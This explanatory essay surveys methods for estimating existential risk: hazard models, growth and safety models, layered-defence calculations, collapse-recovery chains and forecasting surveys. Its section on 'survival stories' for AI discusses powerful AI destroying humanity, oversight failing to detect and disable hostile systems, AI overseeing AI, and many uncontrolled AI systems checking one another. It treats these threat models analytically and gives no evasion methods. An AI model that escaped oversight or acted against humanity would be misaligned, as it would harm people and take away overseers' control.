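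*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the same kind of comparison to argue for going slower. In its example, delaying artificial superintelligence by a year would cut the risk from AI by about 1% and add only 0.0001% of natural risk. It also cites Ord's estimate that nuclear war has about a one in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or roughly 0.001% a year. Delay is much safer on these figures, but they leave out engineered pandemics, and the 1% benefit depends on what people would do with the extra year.

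### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilization passes through a dangerous period between becoming able to destroy itself and learning to control that ability. Following Sagan, Thorstad defines the time of perils hypothesis as the view that existential risk will stay high for several centuries but fall to a low level if humanity survives them.

Anyone who thinks that risk is high now needs something like this hypothesis to expect a long future. If the hazard is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive only four more centuries on average. Thorstad argues that this also limits the value of reducing the risk. Suppose each century is worth v and the hazard is r per century. Someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, which raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and the expected value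 of all those that follow. The benefit is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

Halving the risk for one century adds half a century to humanity's expected survival, whether the risk per century is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, halving it prevents more, but the future this saves is shorter because humanity faces the same high risk in later centuries, and the two effects cancel out.

Thorstad tries several changes to this simple model. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20% per century, but about 5 million v when it is 0.02%. If every century is instead worth v, even a 90% cut in the risk of all centuries is worth only 45v when the risk starts at 20%.

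A time of perils makes a bigger difference. Let the hazard be r for N centuries and much lower after that, and write V for the value of the safe future that follows. Most of the benefit of cutting this century's risk then comes from the term

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V

This table shows the total benefit of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, when the risk during the perilous period is 20% per century. The unit is the value of one century.

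| Hazard per century after the peril | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The benefit is large only if the peril is short and the period after it is very safe. Humanity is unlikely to survive a long peril. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 11%, and the chance of surviving 50 is about one in 70,000.

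Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support the very large fall in risk that the hypothesis requires. Greater unity between nations, for example, would make governments care about more people. But two countries already hold more than 15% of the world's population each, so a unified world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either does now. There is a large gap in his case, because he does not address the argument that AI could end the peril by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks.

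"Probably false" may also be too weak a claim to support his conclusion. Someone with only 10% credence in a two-century peril followed by a hazard of 0.01% would still value the cut at about 16 centuries. The value would fall to a fraction of a century only if we were very confident that no such safe period is coming.

### Whether faster growth can be safer

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer a reason why risk might fall, and argue that faster growth would usually help. They begin with a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises through every level once. The total risk is

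X = ∫ (hazard at A ÷ speed of progress at A) dA

and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). They set natural risks aside, so "forever" here means never suffering a catastrophe of humanity's own making. Doubling the speed of progress through some range of technology halves the time spent there, and therefore halves the risk from that range. If X is finite, any acceleration makes survival more likely. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain anyway, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference.

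Stopping technological progress is eventually fatal in this model, because the hazard at that level of technology then lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If the world were sent back often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

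The result assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. In their own counterexample, safety measures improve at a fixed pace and scale the hazard down in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², while technology scales it up in proportion to (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, X is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If faster progress raises k to 1.5, X is infinite and that chance falls to zero.

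Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let a planner spend some of society's income on safety. If x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, the hazard is

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

Technology would keep making the world more dangerous if the planner gave up no consumption for safety (x = 1). But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar curve some economists expect pollution to follow as countries get richer. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, faster growth may then raise the risk in each year but shorten the period of risk.

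Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, and if γ is higher, each doubling is worth less. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard falls like 1/t, which is too slow, and below 1 it settles at a constant level. In that last case, speeding up could shorten humanity's expected lifespan, since a world that stopped at a primitive and fairly safe level might last much longer before its catastrophe. Comparing the two paths' chances of surviving forever would not reveal this difference, because both chances would be zero.

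In the main simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and today's hazard is 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving forever. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points and immediately raises the hazard to about 0.12% a year. Someone comparing the two paths over only the next few years would therefore prefer the one with the lower chance of long-run survival.

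The simulated period of peril also lasts much longer than the two centuries in the most hopeful column of Thorstad's table. Less than a tenth of the total risk comes before the peak, and the model's equations imply that the hazard would still be roughly 4% per century 300 years after it. If growth slowed, the hazard might fall too slowly for humanity to survive. With the same values of α, β and γ, survival would require technology to eventually grow faster than the fifth power of time.

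The most important assumption is that β is greater than α, meaning that people can always reduce the hazard by spending all their additional income on safety. If this is false, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume it without measuring it. Thorstad's asteroid example suggests how the assumption might fail, because the technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. Goff similarly criticises the models in *Scale and Existential Risk* for treating technology as a single thing and for being theoretical rather than empirical.

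Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner, because consumption caused the danger in it, whereas most people who think the risk is high blame technology. The 2024 model answers that objection by letting technology raise the hazard directly. But Thorstad also pointed out that safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it. This problem remains, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes another way the planner could fail. If a powerful AI's values became fixed before anyone realized that consumption increases the risk, the AI might never take the necessary precautions.

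The case for speed is weaker for transition risk. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time taken and multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is below 1, going faster is safer. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, as in Russian roulette with a fixed number of shots. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk. When risk comes only from new developments, the safest choice is to stop altogether, which is the opposite of the safest choice under the state-risk model.

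Safety spending can make faster progress safer here too. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration reduces risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. This limit is high partly because the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy.

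In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Someone deciding whether to speed up growth would still need to know whether the present rate is above or below the risk-minimizing rate, and that depends on quantities such as β and ζ that nobody has measured.

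## Breaking a path into stages and chains of states

Few people can directly judge the probability of a catastrophe over a century, and a single figure does not show how one would come about. Analysts therefore split that probability into the probabilities of individual steps, in the hope that each will be easier to estimate. For example, a virologist might know how likely a laboratory is to leak a virus, while a public health official might know how often governments contain an outbreak.

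If a catastrophe requires A, then B, then C, the parts multiply:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The same rule gives the chance of surviving successive periods, and it is always true. But every factor after the first is conditional. The second is the chance of B once A has happened, which may be very different from the chance of B today.

### Three layers of defence

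Most disasters pose almost no risk of extinction, because something stops them first. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), group these obstacles into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making long-term recovery impossible. A threat has to get through all three, so its probability of causing extinction is

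p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

Suppose c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 2%, so that p is 0.1%. Taking one percentage point off e would halve p. Taking one point off c would reduce p by only a tenth, and taking one off g by a fiftieth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor we can halve the most times with the money available, since halving any of them halves p. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so little can be done about g, and the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

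When every layer has a decent chance of stopping a threat, the cheap improvements to any one layer soon run out, so a large budget should cover all three layers, a strategy called defence in depth. With a small budget, it may be better to spend everything on one layer.

This analysis leaves out interactions between the layers, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment. Some conditions, which they call risk factors, weaken several layers at once. A regional war could damage the international cooperation that prevention, response and resilience all rely on, even if the war itself didn't threaten extinction. They give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic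 there, and the congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing and departing planes on separate routes.

A shared weakness like this can greatly change the total risk. Suppose international cooperation is equally likely to turn out good or bad, and each layer has a 10% chance of failing if it is good and a 50% chance if it is bad. Averaged over the two cases, each layer has a 30% chance of failing, and multiplying the three 30% chances together gives a risk of 2.7%. But the true risk is the average of 0.1% and 12.5%, which is 6.3%. If prevention fails, cooperation is probably bad, so the chance that response fails too is 43% rather than 30%. If both have failed, the chance that resilience fails is 48%. Someone who asks three experts about the three layers separately could easily miss this, even if each expert's answer is correct.

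### Collapse and recovery

A threat passes through the three layers once, but civilization could collapse and recover many times. A Markov chain, like the four-state example in which the world drifted between catastrophe and safety, can represent this if some of its transitions lead back to earlier states.

Suppose humanity is now in a perilous state. From there, it has a 0.5 chance of reaching lasting security, a 0.3 chance of collapsing and a 0.2 chance of going extinct. After a collapse, it has a 0.6 chance of returning to the perilous state and a 0.4 chance of going extinct. Write x for the survival probability from the perilous state and y for the survival probability from collapse. Then

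x = 0.5 + 0.3y

y = 0.6x

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.5 + 0.18x, so x is 0.5/0.82, or about 0.61, and y is about 0.37. These figures allow for any number of collapses, because a civilization that recovers has the same chance x as it had at the start.

Extinction would reduce humanity's chance of survival from x = 0.61 to zero. A collapse would reduce it to y = 0.37, a loss 40% as large. If the chance of return were only 0.3, x would be 0.55 and y would be 0.16, and the loss from a collapse would be 70% as large as the loss from extinction. In both cases, the relative loss is one minus the chance of return, because y is always the chance of return multiplied by x.

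The chance of returning from collapse can also determine which of two paths is safer, for example when the second path has half the direct risk of extinction but a higher chance of collapse.

| Path | Survival if the chance of return is 0.6 | Survival if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Security 0.5, collapse 0.3, extinction 0.2 | 61.0% | 54.9% |
| Security 0.45, collapse 0.45, extinction 0.1 | 61.6% | 52.0% |

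The ranking reverses when the chance of return is about 56%. Someone who looked only at the direct risk of extinction would always choose the second path.

A more detailed model of this kind has seven states.

| State | Condition of civilization |
|---|---|
| Extinction | No valuable life from Earth survives |
| Survival | People struggle to stay alive in the years or decades after an extreme catastrophe |
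| Preindustrial | Technology is below the level of the first industrial revolution |
| Industrial | Industry exists, but people cannot yet build anything able to destroy their own civilization |
| Perils | People can build such things, and do not yet have several self-sustaining settlements on different planets |
| Multiplanetary | At least two settlements could each carry on without the others |
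| Interstellar | Self-sustaining colonies exist around at least two stars, or are certain to |

The survival probability is the chance of reaching the interstellar state, which counts as existential security. Permanent stagnation has no separate state because a civilization that never leaves the solar system will eventually die with the sun. An interstellar tyranny would count as a success, although Bostrom would call it a flawed realization.

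The simplest version of the model is cyclical. A civilization that has rebuilt its industry has the same prospects as any earlier one at that level, as in the small chain above. In a second version, the decay model, the prospects depend on how many collapses have already happened. Later civilizations might have no easily accessible coal or phosphorus, though they might also be more careful with dangerous technology. Suppose a first collapse in the small chain permanently lowers the chance of security from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the chance of extinction from 0.2 to 0.3. That collapse then reduces the chance of eventually reaching security by 50% as much as extinction would, instead of 40%, even though the chance of return is still 0.6.

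The rate of decay affects how people should prepare. If each collapse uses up scarce resources, humanity may have only a few attempts. Leaving resources for later civilizations could then matter more than helping them recover quickly, and a nuclear war that destroyed useful materials could be worse than a pandemic that left them intact. If decay is slow but each attempt is unlikely to succeed, small lasting harms matter more. With 200 attempts and a 1% chance of success in each, humanity would have an 87% chance of eventually succeeding. If lasting pollution reduced the chance per attempt to 0.7%, the total would fall to 75%.

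A third version of the model divides the perilous period into years of technological progress, so that it can include smaller setbacks. Suppose the risk of a civilization-wrecking catastrophe is 0.2% a year, and an economic depression delays progress by ten years. The delay adds about 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe before humanity settles other planets. If the catastrophe would reduce humanity's long-run chances by a fifth, the depression lowers those chances by about 0.4%. This is a much smaller loss than extinction, but depressions are much more common.

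One early set of inputs for a simple calculator based on these states gives the following results.

| Starting point | Chance of becoming interstellar | Loss compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.52 | – |
| After a fall to preindustrial conditions | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| After a fall to industrial conditions | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| In a later perilous period | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Once multiplanetary | 0.78 | A gain of 0.50 |

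The modeller who chose the inputs calls them guesses, including the assumption that later civilizations will be much less successful than ours, which is why a return to the perilous state brings the chance back to only 0.28. A more detailed calculator, with about 65 inputs, gives a chance from today of 0.38 in a pessimistic scenario and 0.70 in an optimistic one. A fall to preindustrial conditions lowers that chance by 44% as much as extinction would in the pessimistic scenario, but only 17% as much in the optimistic one. The calculators are more useful for finding which guesses matter than for estimating how safe humanity is.

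Like the four-state example, these models leave out any history that is not part of the present state. A preindustrial society 500 years after a collapse is in the same state as one 10,000 years after it, though by the later date forests would have regrown and most of the excess carbon dioxide would have left the atmosphere. The decay model captures some of this history by counting collapses, but it leaves out the time between them. Each input to the simple calculator also has to be an average over all visits to a state, but to work out that average we would need to know how many visits to expect, which is part of what the calculator is meant to estimate.

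The boundaries between states are also vague. A well-stocked bunker might or might not count as a self-sustaining settlement. The models leave out changes in values after a collapse, and they treat interstellar civilization as perfectly safe. They treat AI as a recurring danger, though it may be mainly a transition risk. They also use fixed transition probabilities, which don't change with experience. If humanity were on its hundredth civilization, having neither died out nor reached the stars, people would have good reason to think that both outcomes were unlikely in any one attempt.

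### Survival stories for AI

We can also list the ways humanity might escape a particular threat, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do for AI in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start from an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and they describe two ways each could fail.

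| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI is improving quickly and may help to improve itself |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful | The whole world would have to agree, and each country gains by continuing |
| Alignment | The goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity | Competition for resources, and human attempts at control, could create conflict |
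| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity | More powerful systems require more reliable safeguards, and there are limits to reliability |

The figures cover a few thousand years. Destruction includes near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not include political control by AI that leaves people free in their personal lives. Someone who regards such control as an existential catastrophe would have to add it to the figures.

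They call this a "Swiss cheese" model, after a model of accidents in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm occurs only when the holes line up. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first story fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. They work through several sets of illustrative estimates, in which each percentage is the chance that a story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

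| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, but their chances of survival (34% and 99.99%) differ only by a factor of about three. For someone who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance, they report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%, though the lower figure should be 32%. The range is still very wide, although the person's uncertainty about each story is modest. AI researchers disagree at least as much. The middle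 90% of 1,321 survey answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. To keep it below that, someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus happens must also think there is more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if neither plateau does. This is a useful check on people who dismiss the risk without saying which story they are relying on. But the 5% line is close to the moderate optimist's figure. If all four stories have the same chance, the risk falls below 5% once that chance exceeds about 53%, and it is hard to believe that anyone can tell 53% from 50% here.

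The case against a particular story may also be weaker than it looks. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity, since countries often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that countries deter each other partly because they are similarly powerful, while humans may be unable to deter a much more powerful AI. They add that over thousands of years, conflict between countries could cause extinction too.

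### When one layer depends on another

The preprint of *AI Survival Stories* compares humanity to someone stranded on an island who could be rescued by a boat from either of two companies. The relevant probability for the second company is its chance of sending a boat if the first does not. That chance may be low if a storm kept the first boat in port.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the four survival stories are connected in a similar way. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which would work only if that AI were aligned. Suppose half of oversight's 50% chance of success depends on aligned AI. If alignment has already failed, oversight has a 25% chance of success, and the moderate optimist's risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If instead a third of the 50% depends on aligned AI and another third on banning dangerous research, oversight has a one-in-six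 chance of success after both have failed, and the risk is 10.4%.

Grossi's argument doesn't affect the formula, because Cappelen and colleagues already use conditional probabilities. Someone who had thought carefully about how oversight would work after alignment had failed could still give it a 50% chance of working. The argument applies to people who write down 50% because they have no idea, and then forget that earlier failures are evidence about later ones.

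Grossi also objects that attempting one survival story can change the chances of another, even if the attempt fails. This objection matters more for choosing between paths. Suppose people try to ban advanced AI and research funding disappears, but a powerful system eventually appears anyway, mostly by improving itself. Researchers would then understand it less well than if they had kept working, and might be less able to control it. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where accidents discouraged the research that might have produced safer reactors.

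Suppose an attempted ban has a 20% chance of success, and that alignment or oversight would otherwise have a 60% chance of saving humanity. If the attempt has no side effects, it cuts the risk of destruction from 40% to 32%. But if a failed ban lowers the later chance from 60% to 45%, the risk with the attempt is 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%, so the added layer of protection makes humanity less safe. To compare the two paths correctly, we need a separate set of conditional probabilities for each.

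### Missing routes

Any list of stories may be incomplete. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Dung describes a future with many powerful AI systems, some of them hostile to human goals and beyond human control. Humanity might survive because each system prevents the others from taking over. This future does not fit any of the four stories well, though oversight comes closest. Leaving it out makes destruction look more likely than it is.

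Dung sees the opposite problem in the more traditional method, which lists ways for AI to destroy humanity and adds up their probabilities. If the list leaves one out, the total is too low. He therefore treats an estimate based on survival stories as an upper bound on the risk, and one based on destruction stories as a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one estimate would be wrong.

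A final category for "everything else" does not solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of something without any idea of what it includes. Grossi shows that the result would be arbitrary. Giving a catch-all survival story a 50% chance halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%, but if the category contains four stories, each given 50%, the risk falls to 0.39%. As with counting paths, the answer depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities.

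In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound and are happy to add a fifth story about many competing AI systems, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons for staying away, such as illness or the lack of a babysitter. They would be surprised if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. The comparison is weak because we have seen people miss parties many times and know why they do, but nobody has seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI. Even a fifth story with only a 20% chance of success would lower the moderate optimist's risk to 5%.

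The upper bound also holds only if each story guarantees survival. A scientific plateau would not help if two countries racing to develop AI fought a nuclear war first, a case that Cappelen and colleagues mention but leave outside their model. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh argues that the model needs to be more complicated to cover risks that build up gradually. Cappelen and colleagues reply that it can already cover some of these. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity extinct over several centuries, that would not count as a plateau, because the systems would have been powerful enough to cause extinction. The definition therefore still works, but anyone estimating the chance of a plateau would have to exclude such cases.

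Overlooking a connection and overlooking a route can therefore push an estimate in opposite directions.

| Method | If someone overlooks overlaps or shared causes | If someone overlooks a route |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the ways to be destroyed | The estimated risk is too high, because some futures count twice | The estimated risk is too low |
| Multiply the chances that each way to survive fails | The estimated risk is usually too low, because failures tend to come together | The estimated risk is too high |

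The two errors may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages are misleading when we multiply the probabilities of stages and those probabilities could be wrong by factors of ten or more. Suppose a catastrophe requires two stages, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 1% or 100%. The average for each stage is 50.5%, and multiplying the averages gives 25.5%, but the risk is 1% or less in three of the four possible combinations. Bates puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%.

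In the two-stage example, however, 25.5% is still the right credence in catastrophe if the two uncertainties are independent. The low typical risk is a reason to find out which combination is real, rather than to replace the average. If both stages depend on the same unknown fact, so that both chances are 1% or both are 100%, the right credence is about 50%. Multiplying the two stages' averages would then give only about half the right figure, even though each average is correct.

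Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out a version that leaves no routes out. Let q be the chance that humanity avoids every existential outcome, given that AI has caused a catastrophe on the scale of civilization. Then

existential risk = P(catastrophe) × (1 − q) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

The last term covers cases such as people gradually and permanently losing their influence over the future without a disaster. Dropping the term would mean assuming that this cannot happen.

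Existential risk can fall even when q falls too. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, made up of 8% from which humanity would recover and 2% from which it would not, so that q is 80%. A safety programme then cuts these chances to 2% and 1%. q falls to 67%, although the existential risk from catastrophes has halved. Someone who compared the two paths by q alone would choose the one without the programme.

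Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an equation of this kind is an accounting identity, not a risk estimate. It is true by definition, so it would hold whether the risk were 0.01% or 66%.

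## Where the input probabilities come from

Analysts turn an accounting identity into an estimate by supplying probabilities, which they take from humanity's record of survival, the judgement of experts and forecasters, and simulations that combine many people's guesses. These numbers vary greatly in quality between hazards, and the best ones mostly concern the smallest risks.

### The survival record

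*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes were very dangerous, humanity would probably have died out already, so our survival puts an upper limit on the risk they pose. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant extinction rate, μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). It then identifies rates so high that surviving this long would be unlikely.

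| Record of survival | Yearly hazard that gives a 10% chance of such a record | Yearly hazard that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The 10% is the chance of the record given the hazard rate. To get a credence about the rate, we also need a prior, meaning the credences we held before looking at the record. If every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, we should now give 10% to rates above 1 in 87,000 a year. With a log-uniform prior that has a lower limit of 1 in 100 million a year, we should give them only about 0.6%.

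A hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year is about 0.011% per century, close to Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 for natural existential risk. The genus's survival may understate the risk to a single species, since several of its species died out while others survived. But the typical species of early human and close relative lasted about 620,000 years, which implies a similar hazard of roughly 1 in 900,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also check their limits against other mammals, whose highest estimated extinction rate is 1.8 per million species-years, and against mass extinctions, which have happened about once every 30 million years.

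One possible conflict is an estimate that volcanic eruptions of over 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years. But most of these eruptions cannot have come close to causing extinction. The largest eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

These limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the same method, an extinction risk of about 1 in 35 a year would give humanity a 10% chance of surviving that long. At that rate, humanity would have a 94% chance of dying out within a century. The nuclear record therefore rules out almost none of the risk estimates that people actually hold. The records for engineered pandemics and advanced AI are even shorter.

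Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that the risks people create are larger than the natural ones. They take President Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance of nuclear war in 1962, one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. The risk that year would then have been 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. The argument is reasonable, but both of its inputs are judgements that fossil evidence cannot inform.

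### What survivors can observe

We could not have found that humanity died out 100,000 years ago. If a species always needed 195,000 years to develop science, any scientists who studied their own past would find at least 195,000 years of survival, however dangerous their planet was. Only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record would be evidence about that danger. Researchers call this effect the anthropic shadow.

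In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of existential risk estimates, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) treat the shadow as a serious problem for figures based on history. They cite David Manheim, who concluded that it makes the link between past pandemics and present risk very uncertain. They also complain that most estimates ignore it, though Tegmark and Bostrom's work on particle accelerators does not.

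Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the shadow is strong only if the time needed to develop science is almost fixed. Science might instead depend on a lucky step, such as a mutation that makes language possible, which is equally likely to occur in any year. In that case, if the extinction hazard were very high, the few species that reached science would have taken the step unusually early and would have short histories. For example, with a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year and a step that takes a million years on average, the typical successful species would reach science after only about 1,000 years. Under this model, a long record is therefore still good evidence of a low hazard, and the correction raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is.

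The limits fail if early science is almost impossible. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has about a one in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (the paper gives one in 200 million). To believe that humanity was this lucky, we would have to think it even less likely that science could arise within the first 10,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that overconfident. They point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If the timing of such behaviour could vary that much, the timing of science probably could too.

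They are probably right about natural extinction risk as a whole, partly because the fossils of other species are much less affected by the shadow. Even if they were wrong by a factor of two, the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year would rise only to about 0.23% per century. Near misses can also help, because people survive to record them. Beard and colleagues mention Gordon Woo's proposal to include them in estimates of very rare events.

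### Doomsday arguments

Another argument starts from our place in history instead of its length. Suppose humanity will either die out soon or spread through the galaxy, and that a long-lived humanity would contain R times as many people. If you regard yourself as a random member of the human race, you would be very unlikely to be among the first people in a long-lived one. Under this argument, you therefore divide the odds of long survival by R. If the odds start out even and R is one million, the chance of long survival falls to about one in a million.

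Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, consider a universe with many civilizations, of which a fraction f are long-lived. They treat you as a random observer from all of these civilizations. The share of observers who live early enough to see what we see is

1 / (1 + f × (R − 1))

If half of all civilizations were long-lived, only about one observer in 500,000 would be this early. Being early is therefore evidence that f is small. If every value of f seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that our own civilization will be long-lived becomes

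1/ln R − 1/(R − 1)

which is about 7% when R is a million. This is well below the 50% we started with, but far above one in a million.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. If civilizations must survive two independent threats, and every survival rate for each threat is equally likely, the argument lowers the chance of long survival from 25% to about 1%. With five threats, the chance falls from 3% to about one in 5,000. Gerig and colleagues also compare two priors over the number of threats, assuming that half of all civilizations survive each one and that R is a billion. Both priors give roughly a 40% chance of long survival before the argument is applied, and hardly anyone could say which of the two they hold. Afterwards, one gives about 2% and the other about four in a million, because the second assigns more probability to very large numbers of threats.

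The argument also fails under the self-indication assumption, which treats you as a random member of all the observers who might have existed. A theory with more observers then starts with more credence, which exactly cancels the evidence from being early. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagree with one another about whether to accept this assumption. It would also remove the anthropic shadow, even if science took a fixed time to develop, because a low hazard would leave more species alive to ask the question.

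Beard and colleagues rate doomsday arguments very low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and practical use, though they think the arguments could still inform a prior. Published results range from less than a 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century. These arguments are even less useful for comparing paths. If R is the same on every path, the traditional version divides all the odds by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

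### The persuasion tournament

For new technologies, most probabilities come from asking people for estimates. The largest structured attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams.

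The Forecasting Research Institute could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so it used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. The institute also offered prizes for persuasive explanations. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results, and Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives a breakdown by hazard. The tournament counted the death of over 10% of humanity within five years as a catastrophe, and a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction.

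| Risk | Superforecasters' median, by 2100 | Experts' median, by 2100 | Ord's estimate of existential risk, by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | – |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | – | 3.3% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.0043% | – | 0.01% |

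Ord published his figures in 2020 as personal judgements. They should be somewhat higher than the superforecasters' figures because they cover a slightly longer period and include the permanent loss of humanity's potential. These differences can hardly explain why his figure for engineered pathogens is 330 times theirs. For natural extinction, where there is a record to consult, the figures differ by only about a factor of two.

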